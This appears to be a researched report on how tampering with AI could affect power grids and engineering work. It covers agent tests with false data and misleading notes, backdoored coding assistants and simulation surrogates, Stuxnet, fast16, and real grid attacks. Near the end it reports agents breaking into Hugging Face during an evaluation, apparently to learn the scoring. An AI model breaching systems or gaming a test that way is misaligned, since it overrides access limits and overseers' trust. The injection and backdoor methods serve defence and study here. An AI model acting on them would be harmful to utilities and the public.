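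In one group of trials, false sensor data made unsafe requests look safe. A simple program that relied on this data approved all of them. The three models usually checked the meters themselves, detected the discrepancy, and reduced, rejected or escalated the request. They caused no violations in 174 unsafe requests.

Xia then added a note, supposedly from the company that manages the solar installations, stating that verification was unnecessary. Haiku approved two of 29 unsafe requests without reading a meter. Sonnet approved one after reading 12 meters, but not those where the grid model predicted the largest voltage rise. Opus approved none, but with only 29 requests, its true failure rate could still be as high as about 10%.

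Innocent mistakes in the records did at least as much harm as the misleading note. When the records listed a solar installation on the wrong phase (the wrong one of the three conductors that carry the power), the models together caused five violations in 69 unsafe requests, compared with three in 87 for the misleading note. With such small numbers, the difference could easily be due to chance.

With a verification procedure in the prompt, the models no longer fully approved unsafe requests after reading the note. But violations involving the record errors went from 4, 1 and 0 to 1, 4 and 2, a change that could again be due to chance. A check outside the agent, using meter readings the attacker could not change, blocked all three approvals caused by the note.

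The models' caution also meant that they released only 68% to 76% of the solar power they could have allowed when the data was accurate and the request was safe.

### How far the simulations resemble a control room

Both tests leave out much of a real control room. NRT-Bench describes the plant in text and does not model reactor physics in detail. A program with fixed rules replaces the person who approves important actions, and language models fill all five operator roles. Trained staff might have recognised some of the impersonators or phoned to check. The failure rates therefore apply to a team of AI agents and are little help in estimating how often a nuclear plant would become unsafe.

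The power-grid test calculates voltages with proper electrical equations, but Xia chose requests close to the limit and made about half of them unsafe. A real utility should see far fewer unsafe requests. The models also handled one request at a time, without alarms, phone calls or a shift change.

Other simplifications favour the defender. The nuclear test ruled out stolen passwords and direct access to the controls, and a determined attacker might study one utility's assistant for weeks. Al-Refai and colleagues find a mismatch between benchmark tests and real operating requirements in all four fields they review, including power systems. Better tests are probably scarce because it is hard to get access to realistic control rooms and experienced operators. Cost does not explain the shortage, since model fees for Xia's 1,500 trials came to $61.

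### Assistants that nobody approved

A utility can test and restrict the assistants it knows about, but it can't control shadow AI. *From Frontier to Shadow AI* (Baruwal Chhetri, Tariq and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence on shadow AI in these sectors. The study is by CSIRO, the Australian science agency that also produced the switching scenario. Between December 2025 and April 2026, CSIRO interviewed 32 executives, managers and specialists in sessions of 45 to 60 minutes. They came from 27 Australian organisations: ten in energy, ten in water and sewerage, and seven in communications.

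Only one organisation reported no shadow AI, which it attributed to blocking unapproved tools early. At the others, staff mostly used public chatbots to draft and summarise documents, research regulations and technical topics, and get help with code. A few staff had built their own assistants to search internal documents, and employers typically found out only when those staff wanted to share them. Interviewees described no unapproved AI agents and no shadow AI in safety-critical control.

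The researchers observed no major incident, and the smaller incidents were leaks by well-meaning staff, not attacks. Employees had uploaded engineering drawings, spreadsheets and regulatory submissions to public tools, and one organisation's monitoring software had raised more than 1,300 alerts in a month. Several interviewees considered such leaks minor because they contained no customer data, but a substation drawing could still help an attacker write a convincing false document.

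Some interviewees also doubted that colleagues checked the tools' output. One said that people accept an answer because "that's what Copilot or ChatGPT said". If a technician pastes a doctored manual into a public chatbot and copies the answer into a work order, the false information enters the company's records with no sign of where it came from.

The lack of major incidents offers limited reassurance, because the study relied on what senior staff knew and were willing to report, and several organisations did not monitor public AI tools. Field technicians may use AI without their managers knowing. The study was also small and covered only one country, so it can describe how shadow AI arises but cannot reliably estimate how common it is across the industry.

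### Telling manipulation from ordinary error

Language models also make mistakes when every document is accurate. *PowerBench* (2026), a test of agents on power-system data, found that leading models did reasonably well on questions about one device but struggled to compare several. Many failures came after the agent had retrieved the right evidence. Rojas and colleagues add that a model presents correct and incorrect numbers with the same confidence and in the same format, so an operator cannot tell which are correct without rerunning the trusted calculation.

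An investigator with enough time can look for the cause of an unsafe recommendation by repeating the question with and without the suspect document. If the assistant recommends the unsafe action in 18 of 20 runs with the vendor's bulletin in the prompt and in one of 20 without it, the bulletin is almost certainly responsible. If the assistant gives the same bad advice either way, the model itself or another source is the more likely cause.

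Even a clear result would not show whether someone had planted the false passage or the vendor had made a mistake. Xia makes the same point about grid records, where a malicious change and an accidental one look identical. The document's editing history may show which happened, if the utility kept it along with the full prompt and every tool call. David C also recommends this kind of logging because attackers usually need several tries, so failed tool calls can reveal an attack before it succeeds.

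An operator in the middle of an outage cannot do any of this. Thapa and colleagues expect some operators to rely too heavily on the assistant, which is known as automation bias. This bias is older than language models, but they argue that persuasive writing makes it harder to judge when to trust a system. They base this on earlier literature, not on measurements in control rooms.

Operators could get into the habit of skipping checks on an assistant's recommendations. If an assistant makes 60 recommendations in a 12-hour shift and each takes ten minutes to verify, checking them all would take ten hours. If one recommendation in 500 is wrong, the operator will encounter a mistake about once every eight shifts, so skipping a check will nearly always turn out well.

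The same habit exposes the operator to both ordinary and planted errors, but an attacker has more influence over when the planted ones appear. Ordinary errors may come up at any time, mostly during quiet shifts. An attacker can word a false passage so that the assistant retrieves it only for questions about an emergency, when the operator has the least time to check and a wrong switching action can do the most damage.

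Operators under pressure do not always accept a machine's advice. Swissgrid's staff, for example, hardly used the company's balancing tool when it only gave advice, partly because using it took too much time. Under time pressure, operators seem to choose whatever takes the least effort. The danger of over-reliance is therefore greatest when accepting a recommendation is much quicker than checking it.

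## How can compromised engineering software reach a plant?

Engineers settle most of what a controller will do long before anyone operates the plant. An attacker who tampers with the engineering software may therefore be able to affect the plant without deceiving an operator. Two pieces of malware from the 2000s, Stuxnet and fast16, interfered with engineering software, and neither involved AI. AI adds more places to interfere, but researchers have demonstrated most of these attacks only in laboratories.

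### From a simulation to a running controller

Suppose an engineering firm designs the cooling for a large transformer. An engineer simulates the oil temperature at full load and concludes that the fans must start at 65°C. That figure goes into a specification, and a drafting program produces the wiring drawings and a list of signals. A programmer then writes the control program, often in Structured Text, a standard language for PLCs.

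A compiler translates the program into instructions for the PLC, which runs them in a short repeating cycle called a scan. In each scan, the PLC reads its inputs, runs the program and updates its outputs. Before delivery, the firm carries out a factory acceptance test, feeding the PLC simulated signals to check that the fans start when they should. Finally, an engineer connects a workstation to the PLC and loads the program. As Symantec explains in its *W32.Stuxnet Dossier* (2011), the engineer can then disconnect the workstation, and the PLC runs by itself.

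| Where the error enters | Example | What would probably catch it | How it could pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation | The oil seems cooler than it will be, so the engineer specifies 75°C | A calculation with separate software, or measurements on the finished transformer | The factory test checks for 75°C because the specification says so |
| Drawings and signal list | The list assigns the oil sensor to the wrong input | Heating the real sensor and watching the value in the program | The programmer and the tester both rely on the list |
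| Control program | The fans start at 85°C | Code review or the factory test | The fault appears only in a situation that nobody tests |
| Loading onto the PLC | The PLC receives a different program from the one tested | Reading the program back on a clean computer | The compromised workstation displays the tested program |

### Stuxnet's hidden changes to controllers

Stuxnet, which researchers discovered in 2010, changed the program on the PLC and hid the change from engineers. According to Zero Day's *Experts Confirm the Fast16 Malware Was Sabotaging Nuclear Weapons Tests, Likely in Iran* (2026), the United States and Israel created Stuxnet to sabotage the centrifuges Iran used to enrich uranium.

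Siemens' Step 7 software communicates with PLCs through a library, a file of ready-made routines. Stuxnet renamed the genuine library and replaced it with its own version. The false library passed requests for 93 of the 109 routines to the genuine one. It intercepted the other 16, which included those that read, write and list the code on the PLC. Stuxnet could therefore add its own code to the PLC and hide it when an engineer read the program back.

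Symantec found that the malware's working attack required a particular type of PLC connected to at least 33 motor-speed drives from two manufacturers. The malware then monitored normal operation for about 13 days or longer before changing the motors' speed. A test at a plant without this equipment, or a five-day test at a plant with it, would therefore have shown nothing wrong.

Stuxnet also infected Step 7 project files, so that opening a project could run the malware on another computer. An early version, described in Symantec's *Stuxnet 0.5*, could spread when people emailed infected project archives. Engineering firms and their clients routinely exchange such files. Symantec traced about 12,000 infections back to five organisations with a presence in Iran. The infections spanned about 1,800 computer domains, which Symantec attributed to collaboration with partner organisations. Symantec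 suggested that a contractor might have brought Stuxnet into the plant, but called this speculation.

### False simulation results from fast16

The Fast16 malware tampered with an earlier stage of the work, the simulation. The security company SentinelOne published the first analysis of it in April 2026. The Hacker News (2026) reports that the malware dates from 2005 and was designed to produce the same wrong results across an entire facility.

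A month later, Symantec's *Fast16* confirmed that the targets included LS-DYNA and AUTODYN, two programs that engineers use to simulate crashes, explosions and the behaviour of materials. The Fast16 malware altered the simulation software as the computer read it from disk. When a simulation resembled a nuclear detonation, the malware lowered some of the results. In several versions the reduction grew gradually, so a graph of the results showed no sudden drop.

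An engineer who distrusts a result can repeat the calculation on another computer. SentinelOne's report, quoted in Security Affairs' *Fast16*, notes that a check on a separate system would have foiled fast16's sabotage. But the malware copied itself to other computers on the same network, so a colleague's machine would probably have given the same wrong answer.

The malware could handle up to ten versions of the simulation programs. Its developers apparently added support for an older version after a newer one. Symantec suggests that the engineers had gone back to the older software when they saw strange results. If so, they had blamed the program for those results.

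The code shows what fast16 could do, but not whether it ever misled anyone. David Albright, a physicist who studies nuclear programmes, told Zero Day that Iran was the likely target and that engineers would probably not have found a 1% to 5% change unusual. Symantec thinks an expert might have spotted inconsistencies, because the malware changed individual outputs without adjusting the values that depended on them.

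Albright also doubts that the false results would have reached real equipment. Fast16 made good designs look bad, which would mainly have wasted the engineers' time. In a power project, making bad designs look good would be more dangerous, because engineers have less reason to recheck a design that seems to work.

### The ransomware attack on MathWorks

An attacker can also disrupt engineering work by making the software unavailable. Engineers use MATLAB and Simulink, both sold by MathWorks, for calculations and for modelling control systems. An add-on can convert a Simulink model into Structured Text for a PLC.

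Many of MathWorks' online services stopped working on 18 May 2025. Eight days later, the company confirmed in its public incident log, *May 2025 Ransomware Attack* (2025), that ransomware was the cause. Users could download software and activate licences again on 28 May, and the last service on the log returned on 5 June.

The outage affected more than the website because MATLAB had by default depended on the company's licence servers for about five years, according to SciVision's *Mathworks / Matlab ransomware May 2025*. An IT manager at an engineering firm told Jones of *The Register* that difficulty getting new licences was "really hampering our projects".

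The incident log lists unavailable systems but no altered software. A PLC that already has its program keeps running without MATLAB, so a MATLAB outage mostly delays new designs and corrections.

### What AI adds to the workflow

None of these attacks targeted an AI component. The table shows how AI gives attackers further ways into the same work.

| AI in engineering work | How tampering could enter | Evidence so far |
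|---|---|---|
| Assistant that writes PLC code | Poisoned training examples, hidden instructions or an altered update | An attacker altered a general coding assistant, and researchers have poisoned models that write chip designs. No public case involves PLC code. |
| Learned substitute for a simulation | A poisoned archive of simulations, or altered inputs | Laboratory only |
| Agent connected to engineering programs | Prompt injection, a malicious project folder or a flawed connector | Researchers and vendors have found such flaws in general coding tools. No public case involves a plant. |

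### How good is AI-written PLC code?

AI-written code can compile and still be wrong, even without an attacker. In *Compilation Is Not Correctness*, Chen, Hu and colleagues (2026) had eight language models write programs for 301 small control tasks, using four methods. They gave each program and a reference program the same inputs and compared the outputs after every scan. Of 9,632 attempts, 84% produced a program that compiled, but only 72% produced one that matched the reference throughout. About one in seven of the programs that compiled did not match the reference.

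When simply asked for a program, GPT-5.5, the best of the eight models tested, produced code that compiled in 97% of cases and worked in 84%. Newer models may do better. Across all eight models, the success rate was 87% on tasks whose reference program had up to 20 lines, but fell to 49% when it had more than 80.

In one task, the program had to shift a row of four on/off values by one place. GPT-4o's version updated them in the wrong order, so the new value overwrote all four. The outputs were wrong for two scans, until a reset made them match the reference again. A tester who checked only the final state would have approved the program.

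These mistakes were accidental, so the failure rates do not measure how often sabotage would succeed. But a saboteur could choose a fault that appears just as briefly, or only in rare conditions.

*Vendor-Aware Industrial Agents* (Kersting, Rummel and Benndorf, 2025), a paper by researchers from Fraunhofer and Mitsubishi Electric, describes a PLC coding assistant that can run small models on a company's own equipment, because Mitsubishi Electric and its customers do not trust cloud providers. Running the assistant locally keeps project files away from a cloud provider, but the company must still trust any model it downloads. The assistant also compiles code in the chat window, but compiling would not reveal a malicious program that follows the rules of the language.

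### Poisoned coding assistants

The closest laboratory parallel to a poisoned PLC assistant comes from chip design. *SafeTune* (2026) considers developers who adapt a language model using example requests and matching designs from public repositories or company archives. An attacker adds examples that pair a request containing a rare phrase with a design containing hidden malicious logic. When a user's request later includes that phrase, it triggers a backdoor, as in the poisoned forecasting models, and the adapted model writes the malicious logic into the user's design. The attacker needs only a way to get examples into the collection, not access to the model or the training software.

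A PLC assistant poisoned in this way might omit an alarm only when a request names a certain pump. Public PLC code may be easy to poison because much of it comes from a few repositories. In Chen and colleagues' collection, the three largest repositories supplied about half of the tasks. If a model's training data were similarly concentrated, altering one popular repository could affect much of it.

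*Breaking Customized LLMs for Coding* (2026) notes that outsiders usually cannot reach a big commercial model's training data, which makes the model harder to poison. Researchers have therefore turned to attacks on assistants made by customising such models. Whoever writes an assistant's standing instructions can hide one that takes effect only when a trigger appears. An engineering firm that adopts a ready-made "PLC expert" from an unknown supplier would be taking this risk.

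A compromised language model can affect commands sent to machines as well as the code it writes. In *From Prompt to Physical Action* (2026), researchers poisoned an adapter, a small add-on file that changes how a language model behaves. They trained it to issue a chosen robot command whenever a trigger phrase appeared, whatever the user had asked for. This was a laboratory test with a robot, not industrial control equipment.

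### The altered Amazon Q extension

An attack on Amazon Q Developer, an AI coding assistant available as an extension for the code editor Visual Studio Code, used a much simpler method. AWS's *Security Update for Amazon Q Developer Extension for Visual Studio Code* (2025) explains that an access token in the system that builds the extension had excessive permissions. An attacker used the token to add malicious code to the public source repository, and the release process automatically included it in version 1.84.0.

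In July 2025, AWS distributed a compromised version of its Amazon Q Developer extension for VS Code, but a syntax error prevented the malicious code from running. According to Nudge Security's *Amazon Q Developer Extension for VS Code compromised with a malicious prompt* (2025), the attacker wanted to delete users' files and cloud resources. AWS replaced the credentials, removed the code and released a clean version.

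The attacker compromised the AI supply chain by changing the software around the model, not the model itself. Amazon Q is a general programming tool, and the attack caused none of the intended damage. The attack still matters for engineering software because the malicious code arrived in an official update, so checking that the update came from AWS would not have stopped a user from installing it.

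Other flaws in Amazon's coding tools resemble Stuxnet's use of project files. AWS's *CVE-2026-12957 and CVE-2026-12958* (2026) warns that opening a malicious project folder could run commands from its configuration files if the user agreed to trust the folder. AWS's *Amazon Q Developer and Kiro* (2025) describes prompt injection through a malicious file. If the user had the assistant access the file, some commands could run without confirmation, and invisible characters could hide them.

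Engineers often open folders from clients and subcontractors, so a request to trust a folder would not seem strange. Siemens' PLC-programming agent, Eigen, may also have to work with such folders. There is no public report of an attack on Eigen.

### Learned substitutes for simulations

A conventional program may need hours to calculate how a fluid flows through a heat exchanger. A neural operator, a neural network trained on the results of many such calculations, can give an approximate answer in milliseconds. Engineers can use it to compare many designs or estimate conditions inside a running plant from a few sensor readings.

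*Adversarial Vulnerabilities in Neural Operator Digital Twins* (Roy, Kobayashi and colleagues, 2026) reports attacks on four neural operators trained on a simulated heat exchanger. Each used 102 inputs: the fluid's speed and temperature at the inlet, and the heat entering at 100 points along the wall. On normal inputs, their average errors were between 1.3% and 1.5%. The attacker could query a model but didn't know its internal workings, and kept every altered input within its normal operating range. Finding an attack took about two minutes.

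The table shows the share of 310 test cases in which the attacker pushed the error above 30%.

| Neural operator | Up to 1 input changed | Up to 3 inputs changed | Up to 10 inputs changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIMONet | 9.4% | 13.1% | 36.1% |
| NOMAD | 8.6% | 22.6% | 62.3% |
| S-DeepONet | 17.1% | 94.5% | 100% |
| POD-DeepONet | 24.5% | 25.2% | 29.6% |

The four models were almost equally accurate on normal inputs, so an engineer could not have picked the most robust one by its accuracy. Random changes of the same size almost never worked, and a common statistical check for unusual values flagged none of the successful single-input attacks.

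The paper's summary reports errors of 37% to 63% from changing fewer than 1% of the inputs, which would mean one input out of 102. But in the detailed results, no single-input attack caused an error as high as 40%, so the larger errors must have required changing more inputs. The study also assumes that the attacker can already alter sensor data, which in design work would be equivalent to having access to the engineer's input files. *Beyond Uniform Sampling* (2026) describes defences for neural operators as largely unexplored.

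Poisoning the training data can produce false results that are harder to recognise. Liu and Liang (2026), in *Wrong-Physics Backdoors in Neural PDE Operators*, studied archives that store solutions to the same problem for several values of a physical property, such as a fluid's viscosity. The attacker adds a small trigger to some of the inputs and links them to the solution for the wrong value. After training, the model *f* behaves as follows:

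*f*(*x*) ≈ *G*_λ(*z*), but *f*(*x* + *t*) ≈ *G*_λ′(*z*)

Here *z* is the problem, *x* is the input that describes it and *t* is the trigger. *G*_λ(*z*) is the correct solution for the intended viscosity λ, and *G*_λ′(*z*) is the solution for a different viscosity λ′. In a test on two-dimensional fluid flow, the poisoned model's average error on normal inputs was only 1.9%. With the trigger, every prediction was closer to the wrong solution than to the right one.

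Checking whether the answer looks like a real flow may not reveal the attack, because the false answer closely resembles a real flow of a different fluid. Liu and Liang expect that checking each sample against its intended viscosity would catch it. The attacker also needs permission to change the archive and must later get the trigger into an engineer's input. As with fast16, the calculations would be plausible but false, though the attacker would not have to alter the simulation program.

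### Shared model files and connectors

Engineering firms can build AI tools from models and libraries downloaded from public platforms. A model file consists mainly of numbers, but some formats can contain program code that runs when someone loads the file. A malicious file could therefore compromise a workstation before anyone asks the model a question.

Firms also need connectors to link a model to other software. Many connectors follow the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for giving language models access to tools. If a connector can change a PLC project, a flaw in the connector may let an attacker change the project too.

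*Fault Lines in the AI Ecosystem*, a report by Girnus, Ciancaglini and colleagues for the security company TrendAI, counted 2,130 publicly disclosed AI-related vulnerabilities in 2025. That was 34.6% more than in 2024, while disclosures for all software rose by 17.9%. The 2025 total included 95 vulnerabilities in MCP servers, the programs that provide these connections, and 52 in the AI supply chain, twice as many as the year before.

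These figures count known flaws, not attacks, and they can rise simply because more people are looking for flaws. Google's audit of a single machine-learning library caused a jump in 2021. About half of the AI-related vulnerabilities disclosed since 2018 are in graphics processors and other AI hardware, or in the software that runs it. TrendAI interprets the recent growth as a sign that attackers are targeting AI as it comes into everyday use, but its figures cannot establish that.

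A known flaw remains dangerous if the fix does not reach users. In *Multi-Agent Framework for Threat Mitigation and Resilience in AI–Based Systems*, Foundjem, Tidjon and colleagues (2025) examined 854 machine-learning software repositories along with other records. They found clusters of vulnerabilities around certain libraries and model-sharing platforms that lacked effective ways to track problems and pass on fixes.

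In July 2026, AI agents broke into one of these platforms, Hugging Face, during a cybersecurity evaluation by OpenAI. METR, an independent evaluator, reported in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that about 700 agents joined the attack. Their main motive seemed to be learning how the evaluation was scored.

This attack used AI against a company that distributes AI components. Nothing about the apparent motive suggests that the agents wanted to alter anyone's models. But an intruder with different aims who replaced a popular model file could reach every firm that downloaded it, including engineering firms the intruder knew nothing about.

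### What code review, simulation and factory testing can miss

**Code review** requires readable code, and owners of old plants have often lost the source code of their control programs. *Trace2ST* (2026) proposes using a language model to reconstruct a program from records of its inputs and outputs. These records cannot reveal a hidden function that never ran during recording. *Downsides of Smartness Across Edge-Cloud Continuum in Modern Industry* (2026) notes that AI-written programs are often hard to interpret, which can make them difficult to review even when the source code is available.

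Formal verification can supplement human review by checking mathematically whether a program could ever break a stated rule. The same survey describes a system that combined formal verification with a language model and raised the rate of successful code generation from 50% to 72%. Formal verification can cover situations that a tester would not think of, but a fault that breaks none of the stated rules will still pass.

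Simulation is a useful check only if it is independent of the work it is checking. Fast16 could defeat a check that repeats the calculation on the same network. Two neural operators trained on the same poisoned archive could also agree on a wrong answer, even if they ran on separate networks. Comparing the result with a conventional simulation or with measurements from similar equipment would be a better check.

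Factory testing can miss faults that last only a moment. Chen and colleagues examined 157 faulty PLC programs and found that checking only the final scan missed 98 of them, while checking every fifth scan missed 34. A tester who records every fifth scan has only a 40% chance of seeing an output error that lasts two scans.

Chen and colleagues had language models write tests before writing the programs, then used the tests to choose the best of five attempts. Along with automatic repair of compilation errors, this raised the success rate from 75% to 83%. But a model that misunderstands a requirement can make the same mistake in both the program and its tests. An agent that checks its own work therefore still needs tests from someone who has read the requirement independently.

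A factory test also cannot cover changes made after it ends. Reading the program back from the PLC would reveal a later change, but not if the engineer uses a compromised workstation. Symantec found that engineers could recognise a PLC infected with Stuxnet by examining its code in a clean environment. To find an unfamiliar change this way, they would also need a copy of the tested program that the attacker could not have altered.

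## What could a compromise disrupt?

Tampering with a power company's AI would most likely raise its costs or reduce its safety margin. A blackout would usually require a second failure at the same time, because grid operators already plan for broken equipment and bad forecasts. In the best-known attacks on power and industrial plants, the intruders sent commands to equipment or sabotaged its controllers, and did not need to compromise any AI.

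### How the grid absorbs faults

Power stations must match demand from moment to moment because the grid itself stores almost no electricity. When a generator fails, the others slow down slightly as they take on its load, and the grid's frequency falls below its normal 50 hertz (60 in North America). Within seconds, automatic governors on the remaining generators raise output. Automatic generation control then restores the frequency, and operators start other plants so that the fast-responding ones are available again.

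All of this requires spare capacity, known as reserve. Jahanshahi, Rashidi Golrouye and colleagues (2026) note in *Coordinating Power Grid Frequency Regulation Service with Data Center Load Flexibility* that the reserve for regulating frequency typically comes from fossil-fuelled power stations. If the reserve runs out and the frequency keeps falling, relays automatically disconnect groups of customers so that the rest of the grid can keep running. In much of Europe, this starts at about 49 hertz.

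A protection relay measures the current and voltage on a line or transformer. If the values indicate a fault, such as a tree touching the line, the relay opens a circuit breaker to disconnect the equipment, often within about a tenth of a second. Most relays follow fixed settings and use local measurements, so a false forecast or a manipulated AI assistant in the control room does not affect them.

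Once the breaker opens, the line's power shifts to other lines. Operators therefore follow the N-1 rule, which requires that the grid be able to lose any one line, transformer or generator without overloading the rest. For example, if two parallel lines can each carry 500 MW, the operator limits their combined flow to 500 MW so that either line could carry it alone. The rule does not guarantee that the grid can survive two losses at once, or one loss when the operator is relying on false data.

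### How directly a wrong output reaches equipment

The table ranks AI uses from the most direct to the least. Some of them, such as learned voltage control, exist mainly in research.

| AI use | What a wrong output does | What could still limit the harm |
|---|---|---|
| Automatic voltage control or switching | Changes equipment settings without approval | Fixed limits and protection relays |
| Automatic activation of balancing energy | Makes power stations raise or lower output | Frequency control, and operators who check the results |
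| AI-written controller code | Does nothing until an engineer installs it, then runs without further approval | Review and testing beforehand, separate safety devices afterwards |
| Assistant that recommends switching | Reaches equipment only if an operator accepts it | The operator, or a separate power-flow study |
| Demand or solar forecast | Changes how much generation and reserve staff arrange | Updated forecasts, reserve and imports |
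| Ranking of maintenance work | Delays a repair by weeks or months | Inspections and protection relays |

A compromise that affects the grid directly can do less harm than one that affects it indirectly. A faulty voltage controller on a local grid might affect a few streets, whereas a national demand forecast influences how every large power station runs. Two models with the same average error can also carry very different risks, but Xie finds that many studies report only a model's accuracy or cost savings, without working out what its errors would do to voltage, frequency or reserve.

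### A forecast error and a failed generator

Suppose a grid operator forecasts an evening peak of 10,000 MW and arranges 500 MW of reserve. An attacker has lowered the forecast by falsifying its weather data, and demand is 4% higher than predicted. A 300 MW generator then fails.

| Situation | Available capacity | Demand | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| The plan | 10,500 MW | 10,000 MW | 500 MW |
| Generator fails, forecast correct | 10,200 MW | 10,000 MW | 200 MW |
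| Forecast too low, no failure | 10,500 MW | 10,400 MW | 100 MW |
| Forecast too low and generator fails | 10,200 MW | 10,400 MW | 200 MW short |

The grid could cope with either problem alone. Together they leave it 200 MW short, and the operator may have to disconnect customers.

Usually the operator would have closed the gap before the generator failed. Demand rises over several hours, so by late afternoon the readings would already be above the forecast, and an updated forecast would predict a higher peak. The operator could then cover the 200 MW gap by starting a gas turbine, importing power from a neighbouring grid, paying large customers to use less, or some combination of these.

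Each of these corrections can fail. The updated forecast may rely on the same false weather data. Sunset or a sudden change in the weather may leave operators too little time to react. Imports are unavailable if the connecting lines are full or the neighbours are also short of power, as they may be during a widespread cold spell. Operators can't make up the shortfall if the only idle plants need several hours to start. They may also react too late if the attacker has falsified the demand readings as well as the weather data.

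The attacker also needs luck, because the generator must fail on an evening when the forecast is distorted. If a generator of this size fails during the evening peak on one day in 100, an attacker who distorts the forecast on ten evenings has about a 10% chance of success. The attacker could instead shut down the generator deliberately, but that would probably require a second break-in.

A forecast error of 4% is well below the average errors of 9% to 13% in the laboratory attacks on Swiss forecasting models. The shortfall in this example is less than 2% of demand, and operators could spread it across the grid by disconnecting different districts in turn. The danger would be much greater if other generators or lines also failed before operators restored the balance.

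### Equipment damage

If an attacker makes the model that monitors a transformer give wrong results, the transformer might run too hot for months and wear out early. A relay or a separate temperature switch should still disconnect it before it catches fire, but neither is designed to prevent gradual ageing. The effects could last much longer than an ordinary outage, since a large replacement transformer can take a year or more to arrive.

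A compromised controller could cause damage faster by changing settings too often or running a machine outside its safe range. Stuxnet did this to centrifuges without any AI. Whether an attack through an AI controller could do the same depends on the limits built into the equipment. If a motor's drive caps its speed at a safe maximum, a false command from the AI cannot make the motor run faster than that.

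### Disabled protection

Disabling a relay does not cause a fault, so nobody may notice until one occurs. A backup relay further away should then clear the fault, but it usually acts more slowly and disconnects a larger area. If no backup relay works, the fault current can destroy equipment.

Xie lists delayed protection as a possible consequence of AI errors. This could happen if an attacker poisoned a learned model that a utility used to help detect faults. For now this is a smaller risk than direct sabotage, because intruders who can reach a relay may be able to switch it off without compromising a model. Intruders switched off relays this way at two sites in Poland.

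### Slow economic loss

An attacker could also push a forecast slightly too high. Suppose this leads an operator to hold an extra 100 MW of reserve at £10 per megawatt per hour. The extra cost is £1,000 an hour, or about £8.8 million a year. No customer loses power, and staff may attribute the cost to a difficult market or an imperfect model.

This kind of loss is easier to cause than a blackout because it does not depend on a second failure. It may also be harder to discover, since there is no outage to investigate. How an attacker would benefit is less clear. A power trader could profit from knowing whether a forecast would be too high or too low, but a foreign state would probably prefer a more visible disruption.

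### Slower recovery when operators distrust their data

After a break-in, operators must decide which readings and models they can still trust. Suppose an intruder had access to a utility's archive for six months. Engineers may have to retrain the forecasting model on records from before the break-in, which would not reflect the solar panels customers have installed since. Until they have checked the new model, the operator may fall back on manual methods and keep more generating capacity in reserve.

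Establishing whether an attack took place can take a long time. Spain's grid collapsed on 28 April 2025, and a panel of 49 experts took eleven months to conclude that the causes were oscillations and problems with voltage control and protection, not a cyberattack. Help Net Security's *A battery storage cyberattack would look exactly like a badly tuned controller* reports that the first power plants to disconnect had kept no usable recordings, so investigators had to estimate what triggered the collapse. Power can be restored before such an inquiry ends, but until then a utility may not know whether it needs to remove an intruder or retune a controller.

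### One vendor's model at many utilities

Reserve planning assumes that most errors and failures will not happen together. If ten utilities use unrelated forecasting models, some will predict too much demand on a given day while others predict too little, so part of the error cancels out.

Suppose each utility's forecast has a typical error of 100 MW, measured as a standard deviation. If the errors are independent, the typical error for the group is

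100 × √10 ≈ 316 MW

If all ten use the same compromised model and it is wrong by 100 MW in the same direction everywhere, the total error is

100 × 10 = 1,000 MW

A shared reserve of 500 MW would cover the first figure but not the second. Imports would also become less reliable, because each utility's neighbours would be short at the same time. Even unrelated models make some of the same mistakes, since a surprise heatwave affects a whole region, so using different models helps less than this calculation suggests.

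Thapa and colleagues call this common-mode risk. They argue that AI failures can spread through shared models, data and automated processes, which do not appear on a map of physical connections. The N-1 rule does not address this risk because it covers only the loss of one element at a time, and one faulty update could affect many.

Copies of the same model do not always fail together. Each utility supplies its own data and may have trained the model on local records, so a weakness that matters in one place may be harmless elsewhere. The vendor can also correct every copy once someone finds the problem. There is no public case of a shared AI model causing simultaneous failures at several utilities.

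The Polish attacks of December 2025 show that attackers can exploit a weakness shared by many sites even when no AI is involved. The *Energy Sector Incident Report* from CERT Polska, Poland's computer emergency response team, describes at least 30 wind and solar farms with similar equipment, much of it still using factory passwords. The industry also commonly reuses accounts and passwords across sites, so one stolen password may have given the attackers access to several farms. They damaged equipment at all of these sites on the same day.

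### What real attacks have disrupted

The table covers four well-known episodes, with the Polish one divided by target.

| Attack | Method | Effect | Duration | AI component involved? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ukraine, December 2015 | Intruders used valid logins to open breakers remotely | About 225,000 customers lost power | 1 to 6 hours | No |
| Ukraine, December 2016 | Malware sent commands to breakers at a substation near Kyiv | Part of the Kyiv area lost power | About an hour | No |
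| Triton, Saudi Arabia, 2017 | Malware tampered with safety controllers at a petrochemical plant | Two emergency shutdowns | No confirmed figure | No |
| Poland, December 2025: wind and solar farms | Intruders used default passwords to sabotage controllers | Grid operators lost contact with at least 30 sites | No power outage | None reported |
| Poland, December 2025: large heat-and-power plant | Intruders tried to erase data across the company's network | Some data destroyed, but heat supply continued | No supply outage | None reported |
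| Poland, December 2025: smaller heat-and-power plant | Intruders stopped PLCs | A steam turbine and water treatment shut down | Short plant outage | None reported |

**The 2015 attack in Ukraine** caused the largest confirmed loss of supply in the table. ICS-CERT, the American government's industrial security team, reported in *Cyber-Attack Against Ukrainian Critical Infrastructure* (2016) that the intruders had obtained legitimate logins by unknown means. SANS, a training organisation, and E-ISAC, the North American electricity industry's information-sharing centre, add that an early count of 80,000 affected customers covered only one of the three companies affected. Lecture notes from LMU Munich (2026) put the outages at one to six hours. The companies restored supply by switching to manual operation.

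The 2016 attack used malware, later named Industroyer, that could send commands in the standard communication protocols of grid equipment. The malware also contained a tool for disabling protection relays, but the tool apparently did not work. If it had, restoring power could have been more dangerous, because the relays might not have responded to a fault.

Triton targeted controllers that shut down a plant when pressure or temperature becomes dangerous. The intruders reached an engineering workstation and tried to change the controllers' program. The controllers detected a problem and safely shut the plant down. If the change had worked, the controllers might have failed to act in a real emergency. Triton did not affect a power grid, but it shows that attackers have deliberately tampered with a plant's last line of protection.

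**The Polish attacks** on 29 December 2025 came during snowstorms and low temperatures. CERT Polska found that the attackers had loaded corrupted software onto some controllers at the wind and solar farms and deleted the files on others. Grid operators could no longer monitor or control the sites remotely, but the turbines and solar panels kept generating. The attackers had enough access to stop them, but according to CERT Polska's analysis, losing all 30 sites would not have made the Polish grid unstable that day.

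The heat-and-power plant supplied almost half a million customers. The attackers had prepared for months and stolen administrators' credentials. When they ran a program to destroy files, security software stopped it on more than 100 computers where it had already started. The attackers also overwrote parts of the disks on at least one server.

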